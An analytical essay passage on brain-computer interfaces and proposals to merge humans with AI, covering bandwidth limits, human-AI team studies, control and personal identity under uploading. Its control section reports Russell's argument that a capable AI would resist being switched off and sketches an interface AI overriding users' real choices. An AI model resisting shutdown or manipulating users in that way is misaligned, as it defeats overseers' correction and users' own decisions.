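The gap in scale is also very large. BrainGate's first participant received about 100 electrodes in 2004, and Arbaugh received 1,024 in 2024, so the number doubled about every six years. Going from a thousand contact points to a billion takes another twenty doublings, or 120 years at that pace. Reaching a billion by 2035 would require doubling the number about every five months. Kurzweil would answer that electrodes are the wrong technology to extrapolate from, since a swarm of tiny robots would not need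 a wire for each contact point. That is reasonable, but the forecast then depends on a machine nobody has built, and there is no trend to support it.

### Whether a faster connection would help

Musk expects data rates to rise quickly. In August 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he forecast speeds of 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit per second in five years. Going from Arbaugh's 9.51 bits per second to a million in that time would take almost 17 doublings, or one every three and a half months. The best result in a 2017 Stanford study was 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science, so the rate had doubled fewer than one and a half times in the previous seven years.

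Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, doubt that a healthy person could use such a connection. They measure behaviour by how many different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that do not affect the task. An advanced typist produces ten characters a second, or 10 bits per second at one bit per character. Pressing a key slightly harder does not add to this rate, because the text stays the same.

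Zheng and Meister dispute Musk's claim that a typist's fingers are the bottleneck, using tasks that separate taking in information from moving. If hands were the main limit, people should be much faster at the parts of these tasks that don't use them. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so learning which one it is requires about 65 bits. A record holder took about 5.5 seconds to study the cube, or 11.8 bits per second, with hardly any movement. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

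The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times as much. Zheng and Meister cannot explain the difference, which they call "the largest unexplained number in brain science". They conclude that Musk's brain would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second and that he "could just use a telephone".

The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. The paper's table includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech in a comparison of 17 languages, and up to 50 for recognising objects. The estimates differ partly because researchers account for the predictability of language in different ways. Even the higher estimates don't support the figure of a megabit per second, which is 20,000 times the highest of them.

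Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, accepts most of the numbers but thinks they measure too little. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he imagines a game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop for a picture of a cat and the right hoop for a dog. The decision carries only one bit of information, but seeing the picture, aiming and throwing involve far more, and they are what makes the game fun. People who have lost their sight want to see their children's faces, and a spoken description is a poor substitute. He also points out that an interface needs to record much more than it sends, just as a speed camera has to photograph a number plate in detail to capture a number that takes only a few bits.

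These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they do not support Musk's claim about healthy people. Healthy people already have the rich experience Angle describes, and recording their neurons in more detail would not make them think faster.

Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* why recording more brain signals does not let people express proportionately more. Jiang distinguishes between the signals a device can record, the brain states software can tell apart, and the information a person chooses to express. Progress on one does not necessarily lead to progress on the next. Paradromics has reported more than 200 bits per second in a preclinical test of its device, but cautions that the result cannot be expected to carry over directly to other uses. Better decoding could also detect words a person is only considering or has decided not to say. Someone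 would then have to take time to confirm which words count as speech.

Jiang also allows that Musk could be right. All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas that never reaches the muscles, though nobody has measured one. Jiang thinks large gains are unlikely, partly because the brain evolved to control a body. Brain volume increased several thousandfold during mammalian evolution, but the frequencies of brain rhythms hardly changed, perhaps because muscles kept working at about the same speed.

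AI also makes a low-bandwidth connection more useful. The request "book the cheapest train to Lyon" has about 30 characters, so it carries roughly 30 bits. It takes two or three seconds to say, and an AI agent can then do several minutes of work. As agents get better at guessing what people want, people can get more done with each bit, and the case for brain surgery to send more bits gets weaker.

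Kurzweil's version avoids the objection, at least in principle. In *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles* (Oreskovic, 2026), he says, "We can actually speed up the brain itself; that's the ultimate goal". Zheng and Meister measured existing human brains, and a brain with additional working parts might have a different limit. But the new parts would have to exchange signals with the original ones in both directions, in a form that neurons can use.

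### Putting information into the brain

Cochlear implants already let many deaf people hear by stimulating the nerve from the ear. Jiang cites an experiment in which artificial touch sensations improved a patient's control of a robotic arm. Electrodes deep in the brain reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. They send regular pulses into surviving circuits, but don't do the work of the neurons the disease destroys. This is much cruder than what Kurzweil described in 2001, when he said that the implant "actually replaces" those neurons and took this as evidence that engineers could reproduce parts of the brain.

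Efforts to restore vision show how hard it is to send detailed signals into the nervous system. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. A newer implant, a light-powered chip under the retina, has done better. In a trial published in 2025, 26 of the 32 people who completed a year with it could see significantly better, many of them well enough to read letters and words. Neuralink wants to bypass the eye and stimulate the brain directly. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists the company's human vision trial as "upcoming" and reports a first implant in a blind cat.

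Electrical stimulation is imprecise because it affects every kind of neuron near the electrode. Optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, could be far more selective. Karl Deisseroth, who shared the 2026 Nobel Prize in medicine for the discoveries behind it, expects light-based interfaces to take a little time to build, according to Inside BCI's *Nobel laureate Karl Deisseroth says light-based brain-computer interfaces will take a little* (2026). The nearest medical use of optogenetics is an injection into the eye for people with severe vision loss. The FDA is due to decide on the treatment in the first half of 2027.

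All of these treatments deliver sensations or adjust a circuit's activity. Kurzweil expects people to "download knowledge", which is a different problem. Jiang uses piano playing to explain why downloading a physical skill is so hard. A pattern of brain activity copied from a pianist would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and earlier training, which all differ from the pianist's. Practice adjusts these to one another over years. Stimulation might speed up the practice, but Jiang sees no way for it to replace practice entirely.

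Jiang leaves open whether facts and ideas would be easier to transfer. They do not depend on the shape of a person's hands, but each brain stores them in connections formed by its own history. Kurzweil noted in 2001 that he could not download French to a listener because brains have no ports for copying patterns of connections. His robots are meant to provide those ports, but they would also have to identify which of a hundred trillion connections to change in a particular person's brain, which no existing interface can do.

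## Whether joining with AI would keep humans in control

The best-known supporters of building a dense connection between brains and computers want it mainly for protection. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk argued that people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that he still gives this reason and planned to produce more Neuralink implants this year so that people could keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go wrong.

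Elon Musk said at a summit in Dubai that a fast interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem" (ITPro, *Elon Musk*). The control problem is how to make sure a very capable AI does what people want. The usefulness problem is what people could still contribute once machines are better at most things.

### Why merging might protect people

Musk explained his reasoning in interviews for Wait But Why's 2017 essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. He thinks the more separate an AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. If people can talk to it only slowly, it will "go by itself". With a fast enough connection, he says, "it would be you" and not a separate being. He compares this to the relation between the cortex and the limbic system, an older set of brain structures involved in hunger and fear. A hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic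 system is hungry", and Musk expects people likewise to experience an AI's ideas as their own.

Altman's 2017 argument about two species competing for dominance also relies on shared interests. In a 2016 interview quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he said more starkly that without a merge, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us."

Musk also argued that people might keep up with AI if they think with it, and that they would otherwise end up like house cats, which he said would be a good outcome. He further argued that if billions of people each had an AI extension, they could keep one another in check, so no single group or machine could easily dominate.

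That last argument supports spreading AI widely, which doesn't require implants, since people can use AI on their phones. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI partly for that purpose. Implants could work against it if most of them relied on one company's AI, because a single fault or owner could then affect everyone who used it.

The comparison with the limbic system is less reassuring than Musk intends. The cortex often serves older drives, but it also overrules them when people diet or use contraception. An AI with the same relation to the cortex might sometimes overrule it. Altman's hope for "one team" has a similar weakness, since humans already belong to one species and still fight wars.

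In 1993, Vinge hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but found he couldn't. He warned that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because people evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a machine designed from scratch might be more benign.

Musk conceded that a faster connection would not solve every problem, but thought it was a step in the right direction. He said the interface must not arrive too long after superintelligence. In 2017 he estimated that people without disabilities could be using one in eight to ten years, or by 2027. Neuralink is only now starting its late-stage trial in patients. Altman wrote in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. If AI improves quickly, a slow merger may come too late to protect anyone.

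### The human as the slowest part

A team can work only as fast as its slowest essential member allows. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, and an AI that works 1,000 times faster now does 90 percent of it. The AI finishes its share in about five minutes, but the person still needs ten hours for the rest, so the whole project is only about ten times faster.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If h is the human share of the work and s is the machine's speed relative to a person's, then:

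speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

| Human share | Time for the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 hours 5 minutes | 9.9 times |
| 1% | 1 hour 6 minutes | 91 times |
| 0.1% | 12 minutes | 500 times |
| None | 6 minutes | 1,000 times |

If an AI works a thousand times faster than a person, a team that leaves 10 percent of a 100-hour task to a person still needs ten hours for that part. A competitor that gives the whole task to the AI finishes about a hundred times sooner. A faster AI wouldn't help the team much, because the person's part would still take ten hours.

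A faster connection to the brain saves time on typing and reading, but not on thinking. If an implant made the person ten times faster at everything, the team would need about 65 minutes, still eleven times as long as the machine alone. To keep up, the person would have to think at roughly machine speed.

*SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's objection that the brain has other bottlenecks, which leads to the same difficulty. In *Superintelligence* he argued that removing these bottlenecks would mean upgrading nearly all of the brain, and that the upgrade would amount to an artificial general intelligence. Anyone who had one could skip the surgery, since a computer works as well outside the skull as inside it.

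Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts much of this reasoning but concludes that people should merge more completely. He expects that someone will eventually build a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and that nobody working with hand-held tools could compete with it. ForkLog reports that he considers merging with computers the most natural way for people to keep real influence instead of living like pets. He would start with brain interfaces and perhaps end with uploading. An uploaded mind could run at machine speed, which would remove the bottleneck that remains with an implant. But uploads would still have to compete with AI systems that weren't based on the design of a human brain.

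The calculation assumes that the machine can do the human's share equally well. If it can't, a competitor who removes the person gets faster but worse results. The calculation also assumes that finishing first matters. About a hundred people, each working with an AI on a separate project, could complete as many projects a day as one machine working alone, although their wages would add to the cost. The pressure to remove people is therefore strongest where speed decides who wins, as in financial trading, cyber-defence and some kinds of warfare.

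### What happened to human-computer chess

In 1993, Vinge proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. He hoped they would encourage research on such teams, just as letting computers enter tournaments had encouraged research on AI. The world champion Garry Kasparov tried the idea in June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, in a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The match showed that computers could narrow the gap between two people, by cancelling much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation, but it did not test whether a human and a computer together could beat a computer playing alone.

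An online chess tournament in 2005 allowed any combination of people and machines to enter. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had computer help. Kasparov credited the win to their method of querying the computers, and concluded that a weak player with a good method could do better than a strong computer alone. For years, supporters of human-machine partnership used chess as their standard example.

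Humans contributed less as the programs improved. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself rather than from human games, beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs. The best programs now play so much better than the human champion that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers, nearly all top-level games end in draws.

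Those draws partly reflect the nature of chess. Two perfect players would probably draw, so once a program comes close to perfect play, a partner can add little. Research and government have no such limit, so people might have something to add for longer. Still, human-machine teams had an advantage in chess for only part of the time that machines were improving, as Licklider expected of partnerships with computers in general.

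### Experiments with human-AI teams

Researchers have tested such partnerships on many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 74 papers, selected from 5,126, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The papers describe 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 results. The review compares these results using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

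Teams of humans and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Thomas Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments shows the contrast well because it used the same design for different tasks:

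| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments. Showing people the AI's confidence level or its explanation made no significant difference on average.

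These experiments predate today's systems, so they are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's ability. They also covered a narrow range of partnerships. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, and only three experiments divided the task between person and machine in advance. Teams did somewhat better when creating something, such as a text or an image, though the gain could have been due to chance. The analysis also left out tasks that neither partner could do alone. The pattern still matters for the merger argument, because more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews as AI improves.

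Later trials with language models found much the same problem. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases to manage. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, but no better than GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 study in Nature Medicine, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what might be wrong in medical scenarios. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, but people using the same models did so in under 35 percent, no better than a comparison group without them. This was partly because people left out details the models needed, a problem that better interfaces or a closer connection to the machine might reduce. Poor communication is a weaker explanation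 for the doctors' result, since they benefited from GPT-4 but added nothing measurable to its performance.

People and AI worked together even less on the mathematics that OpenAI published in October 2026. People chose the problems and wrote the prompts, usually one per problem, so in most cases no mathematician guided the work along the way.

This is bad for people who hoped to remain useful in finding proofs, but less clearly bad for human control. Deciding which questions to ask takes little time but can direct a great deal of work, as when a board sets a company's strategy. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay in favour of the merge, describes a future in which everyone is the chief executive of a vast organisation of AI workers. A chief executive doesn't need to think as fast as the whole staff, but does need the staff to follow instructions when nobody is watching.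 Whether AI workers would do so depends on how developers design and train them.

### Who controls the connection

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the danger lies in how AI is designed. Developers give a machine a fixed objective, but they can't specify everything people care about. A very capable machine will then pursue the objective at the expense of whatever they left out. It will also resist being switched off, even if it has no wish to live or dominate, because it can't achieve its objective when it is off.

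If Russell is right, Altman has misdescribed the conflict, because a machine can come into conflict with people without wanting to be the dominant species, and attaching it to a brain would not correct its objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell suggests that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from them.

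Strad, a technology worker who finds the idea of the merge comforting, argues that tying an AI to human thoughts and desires through a brain interface might give it human values more reliably than programming them in. An interface could supply better evidence about what people want, but a machine with the wrong objective could use that evidence to manipulate them. Russell gives the example of social media, where algorithms built to get more clicks learned to change what users prefer. Strad also asks whether connecting to a superintelligence would give people full control of it.

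Altman gives a similar example, in which machines had control over him, as evidence that the merge has begun. He wrote in 2017 that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms, and that he had been extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop.

An implant that sends signals into the brain would give its operator a more direct way to influence people. Even one that only reads signals needs software to work out what they mean. OpenAI expects fast interfaces to rely on AI operating systems that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. Suppose such a system expects a user to choose option A over option B 95 percent of the time. On one occasion the brain signal points to B, and such signals are right 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user wants B is:

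(0.05 × 0.8)/(0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17 percent

The system would therefore choose A, which is sensible if its expectations are accurate. But a company that wanted to sell more of A could raise the expected figure for A, and the system would then override the user's real choice of B more often.

Musk's interface is supposed to make the AI's suggestions feel like the user's own thoughts, which would also make manipulation much harder to notice than on a phone, where the user would at least see the wrong choice on the screen. Wait But Why acknowledges that a hacker might change someone's vote without the person knowing. The essay expects a large "brain security" industry to defend against such attacks, and points out that people cannot replace a head the way they replace a computer. That security might keep out hackers, but it would not protect users from the company that runs the system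 or from an AI with the wrong objective.

### Keeping people involved by choice

The bottleneck calculation shows what competitors gain by removing people, but not that they will be allowed to do it. People may care more about taking part than about getting the fastest result, and they can write that preference into rules. In chess, computers have been stronger than the world champion for two decades, yet organisers ban them from ordinary tournaments and millions of people still follow human players.

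Governments and exchanges also slow machines down when the stakes are high. American stock exchanges halt all trading when prices fall far enough in a day, which gives people time to think even though computers could keep trading. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries are rivals, and minutes could matter in a nuclear crisis, so their agreement counts against the idea that competition always removes people from decisions. But the statement did not provide for inspections, and such restraint would have to hold despite the competitive pressures that Vinge described.

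Rules can also keep people involved in name only. An official who has to approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people almost always had the final word, and where the AI was better than people, their interventions made the results worse on average. Society might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to keep human judgement in criminal trials, but it would be less willing to do so in diagnosing cancer.

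If such rules work, they protect people with and without implants, so merging is not needed for control. If they fail, employers and armies can prefer a machine to a merged person for the same reason they now prefer it to an ordinary one. Merging might still help if people with implants could supervise AI much better than people without them, but nobody has shown that they could.

Rules may also have to protect the choice not to merge. Hyperdimensional argues that people risk losing their primacy if they don't try to augment their brains, and that individuals should decide for themselves. But it also argues that market forces alone probably wouldn't preserve a way to opt out. A worker who needs an implant to keep a job could formally refuse it, but the employer's demand would leave little real choice.

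## Whether a merged person would survive the merger

A worker deciding whether to accept an implant would also want to know whether they would still be the same person afterward. Kurzweil and Altman present merging as the way for humans to survive the arrival of superhuman machines. If the merged being is someone else with the same memories, merging is a form of replacement, and nobody has a selfish reason to choose it.

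Mild forms of merger raise no such doubt, since a patient who moves a cursor with an implant is plainly the same person as before. The doubt concerns forms that could keep pace with AI. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people who want to match machines in speed and capacity will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. The chapter comes from a longer 2010 essay, which describes four possible places for humans in a world of superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Chalmers preferred integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves, because isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere and inferiority would make their lives less significant. But integration is better than extinction for a particular person only if that person survives the merger.

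### Kurzweil's pattern in the stream

Kurzweil's answer starts from patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern continues. In an essay reissued in 2020, he writes that the molecules in his brain change within weeks, so he can't be the matter he consists of. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. He overstates the turnover, because most neurons keep the same DNA for life, but people do survive losing a great many of their atoms.

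He then raises a doubt about his own view. Suppose someone scans him in his sleep and builds an exact copy. The copy has all his memories, but he is still in bed and may not know it exists. If the engineers tell him in the morning that they no longer need his old body, he "may beg to differ." He concludes that the copy is not him, and that copying him and then destroying the original would end him. But replacing his brain bit by bit has the same result, a new brain and no old one, so it should end him too. Yet his body already replaces itself bit by bit. He leaves the puzzle unsolved.

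By 2024 he had taken a side. According to the website Mind Matters (2025), his latest book suggests that a copy probably isn't the original person but that gradually replacing neurons would preserve identity. Mind Matters objects that both procedures preserve the pattern perfectly, so if only one preserves the person, something besides the pattern must matter. The site proposes that this is the soul, but the objection is sound whether or not that is right.

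Other passages in the book favour the view that the copy is the same person. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, criticises Kurzweil's comparison of a mind to a picture file, which looks the same on a floppy disk as on a USB drive. Kurzweil also wonders whether one person's consciousness "may somehow encompass all copies" of the information that defines them. That would remove the puzzle, but the sleeper in his example does not know what the copy is experiencing.

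### One brain, two procedures

Chalmers imagines a man called Dave. In the slow version, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain every month with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months, nothing of the original brain remains. In the fast version, engineers scan the whole brain and run a copy of it on a computer. If they leave the original intact, there are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave.

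Whether Dave survives depends on what makes someone the same person over time:

- *Pattern view*: anyone with Dave's organisation of information is Dave.
- *Bodily view*: Dave lasts as long as his living body does or, in a stricter version, his living brain.
- *Psychological-continuity view*: Dave survives if later memories and intentions grow out of his earlier ones through an unbroken chain of causes.

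Patternism is a computational relative of the psychological view, but the two can differ on who counts as the same person. A distant computer that held Dave's exact pattern by chance would be Dave under patternism but someone else under the psychological view, because nothing in Dave's life caused its memories. Philosophers who hold the psychological view disagree about what kind of cause is required. Some accept any cause, including a scanner, while others require the same brain to carry the mental life forward.

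| View | 1 percent a month | Scan, original destroyed | Scan, original kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Dave survives | Dave survives | Both are Dave |
| Bodily, living body | Dave survives | Dave dies | BioDave is Dave |
| Bodily, living brain | Dave dies | Dave dies | BioDave is Dave |
| Psychological, any cause | Dave survives | Dave survives | Both have a claim |
| Psychological, same brain | Dave survives, if the silicon brain counts as the same one | Dave dies | BioDave is Dave |

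The pattern view is hardest to defend when the original lives on. BioDave and DigiDave soon have different experiences, so they are two people, and two people can't both be Dave. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider illustrates this with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer him into an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, then finds that he is still there, with the tumour. Schneider concludes that having the right pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. The pattern view could also require a person to follow a continuous path through space and time. That would make the man in the scanner the real Jake, but it would also rule out surviving by uploading.

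Another repair is to say that Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave no longer existed. But this makes DigiDave's identity depend on what a technician does to a different body, perhaps in another city.

Philosophers are divided on the question. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a teletransporter, which destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. About 38 percent leaned towards survival and 31 percent towards death. Among those who held a psychological view of identity, 67 percent chose survival, compared with 12 percent of those who held a biological view. In 2020, about 28 percent of the philosophers who answered a question about uploading chose survival, and about 54 percent chose death.

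### Whether speed makes a difference

The case for surviving the slow procedure is that if Dave is the same person after one month, and no later month makes a difference, then he is the same person after 100 months. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say either that replacing some particular 1 percent of his brain kills him or that he dies gradually. Chalmers finds both options hard to accept, partly because the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might then be killing everyone too.

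Chalmers then imagines speeding the process up. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds, or even one that happens all at once. But Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, destroying BioDave can hardly turn DigiDave into Dave. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before any procedure that destroyed his brain all at once. He is confident that gradual uploading is the safest kind, and fairly confident that people would survive it.

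In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber argues for accepting the slow procedure but refusing the fast one. If a garage replaces a car's worn parts over the years, the owner still has the same car, but if the mechanics scrap every part in one day and assemble the same model from new ones, the owner gets a new car. He argues that this is because a lasting object largely causes its own future states, and new parts contribute to this only after they have worked alongside the old ones for a while.

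His toy model has 100 parts, and a new part counts as established after three units of time. If mechanics replace r parts per unit, then once the process is under way:

established parts = 100 − 3r

If the mechanics replace one part per unit, 97 percent of the parts that produce the next state are established. At five parts per unit, 85 percent are, and at ten, 70 percent are. If the mechanics replace all 100 parts at once, none are established.

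This model fills the gap in Kurzweil's position without appealing to a soul, because it explains how gradual replacement could preserve a person when copying doesn't. But it requires giving up patternism, since survival now depends on how the pattern came about. It also doesn't specify how slow the replacement must be for Dave to survive. Nobody knows how long a silicon neuron would take to become an established part of a person, or what share of established parts a person needs. Weber accepts that there may be borderline cases, but this does little to help someone choose between replacement over 100 months and replacement over 100 minutes.

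### Survival without identity

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was the wrong question to ask whether the later person is really you. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) imagines that surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. People have lived on with half their brains destroyed, so he would presumably survive if only one transplant succeeded. If both succeed, he can't be identical to both people, because they are two, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. But it would be strange to call the operation death. "How could a double success be a failure?" he asks. Calling it death would be like calling a drug that doubled your lifespan fatal, except that here the extra years are lived at the same time as the others.

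He concludes that what people care about in survival is not identity. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* put the point as a formula:

personal identity = R + U

R is psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause, and U is uniqueness, meaning that only one later person has R. Dividing the brain removes U but leaves R intact. *Is personal identity what matters?* (Parfit, 2007) treats teletransportation the same way. The person who arrives may not be the person who left, or the question may have no definite answer, but the psychological relations still matter.

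If a scanner counts as the right kind of cause, Dave keeps what matters whether or not BioDave lives on. If the engineers destroy BioDave an hour after the scan, DigiDave lacks only that hour, so on this view Dave's loss is close to forgetting an hour. Kurzweil's sleeper would hardly be reassured. Parfit would trace the sleeper's fear to the belief that any future experience must either be his or not be his. Parfit thought this belief was mistaken but admitted he couldn't disprove it.

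If Dave survives equally as two people, it is also unclear why BioDave alone should keep his house and friends. Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel rather than a printed copy of it. A person could then have many instances, just as a novel has many copies.

### Enhancement that goes too far

Dave's new parts do exactly what his old ones did, but the merger is supposed to make people far more intelligent. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider describes someone who adds a chip for working memory, years later adds another that connects them to the internet, and then keeps adding enhancements. She asks at what point they would stop being the same person. In Nautilus she warns that people who enhance themselves may end their lives "unbeknownst to them". The person who remained would have the earlier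 memories and feel like the same person, so neither they nor their family would notice that anyone had died.

The loss could build up through steps that are each harmless. Suppose each upgrade preserves 99 percent of what is left of a person's original memories, values and habits. After 100 upgrades about 37 percent remain (0.99¹⁰⁰), and after 300 about 5 percent. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that the original person survives this if each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before. Ordinary life supports him, because a woman of sixty may share very little with the girl she was at six, yet we consider her the same person. Parfit's view is less comforting, since the connections that matter come in degrees and few would be left, though there might be no exact moment when the original person was gone.

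Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) prints Schneider's warning beside remarks in which Kurzweil again relies on a definition of "human": "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans." This definition doesn't establish whether a person would survive their own upgrades.

### Whether silicon would feel anything

The example so far assumes that Dave's silicon parts support conscious experience as neurons do. If they can't, he ends up as what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves like him but experiences nothing. Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue that this is unlikely. During the 100 months, Dave's consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade away or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would have ended it. If it faded, he might see only in black and white halfway through, yet still describe colours and believe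 that nothing had changed. It is hard to believe that a thinking person could be so wrong about their own experience, so Chalmers concludes that consciousness probably stays.

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, thinks a person could be wrong in that way. People with Alzheimer's disease tend to notice their decline when they fail at something they once found easy. Someone with perfect replacement parts would never fail, so nothing would alert them that their mind was shrinking. Agar draws on the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. If Searle is right, a computer could also give all the right answers without understanding or experiencing anything.

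Dave would say that he is conscious whether or not silicon supports experience, because the circuits do whatever the tissue would have done, so his answer shouldn't change anyone's estimate. Agar also suggests that consciousness may be impossible above a certain speed, since the brain's fastest work, such as keeping the body balanced, is unconscious. This is speculation, but greater speed is the advantage that people would replace their neurons to get.

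Sarosiek objects that experience depends on a living, vulnerable body, so an uploaded mind would compute without being aware of anything. This objection is stronger against a copy in a data centre than against a silicon brain in Dave's own body, which could still get hungry and get hurt.

In 2026 people in the AI industry disagreed about whether existing AI systems might be conscious. Fortune quotes Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who expects many researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says they are not conscious. Either could be right without settling Dave's case, because a chatbot learned to write as people do, whereas Dave's circuits would reproduce the workings of one particular brain.

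Despite these doubts, merging could become popular whether or not anyone survives it. Kurzweil says there is no objective test for consciousness, but predicts that people will accept machines as conscious because the machines will show all the familiar signs of feeling. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains, the idea that the process kills anyone will seem "faintly ridiculous."

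### Agar's case for refusing

Agar argues that people can decide whether to upload without solving any of this, because uploading by mistake would kill them, while refusing by mistake would only deprive them of some enhancements. He calls the argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's wager about God, and thinks that even someone who is 80 percent sure that computers can think should refuse.

The numbers show what this requires. Let a biological life with moderate enhancements be worth 1, death 0 and an uploaded life v, and let p be the chance of surviving the upload. Uploading is the better bet if:

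p × v > 1

At p = 80 percent, the uploaded life has to be more than 1.25 times as good. If Dave is also 80 percent sure that a conscious upload would be him, p falls to 64 percent and the threshold rises to about 1.56. Kurzweil promises minds millions of times more powerful, which seems far above either threshold.

Agar replies that people's gains in what they want would be much smaller than their gains in power. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average. Moderate enhancement would already give people health, long lives and the ability to learn foreign languages easily. Radical enhancement might even make their lives worse by their present standards. Parents would find it as chilling to learn that they will stop caring about their children as to learn that they will be unable to protect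 them.

The philosopher Neil Levy, whose criticism IEET describes, takes no position on whether uploading is rational but objects that the wager's principle of choice fails to guide action. The wager is also a weaker argument against uploading for people near death. Agar assumes that medicine will greatly extend biological lives before uploading becomes possible, so candidates will have a lot to lose, but he allows that the bet could be rational for someone who is terminally ill. If staying biological is worth only a tenth as much as ordinary life, and life as an upload is no better than ordinary life, uploading is a good bet at any chance of survival above 10 percent. Without the medical advances, everyone who grows old eventually reaches that position. The wager would then be a reason to delay uploading until near the end of life, much as Bernal imagined, rather than to refuse it for good.

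Before that point, he would let people replace outlying parts of the brain, such as those that process vision, but not the parts responsible for conscious thought. That limit is sensible for anyone who wants to be sure of surviving, but thinking would still depend on neurons, so a person who merged only that far would be far too slow to keep up with the machines.

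## Utopian and apocalyptic readings of the same story

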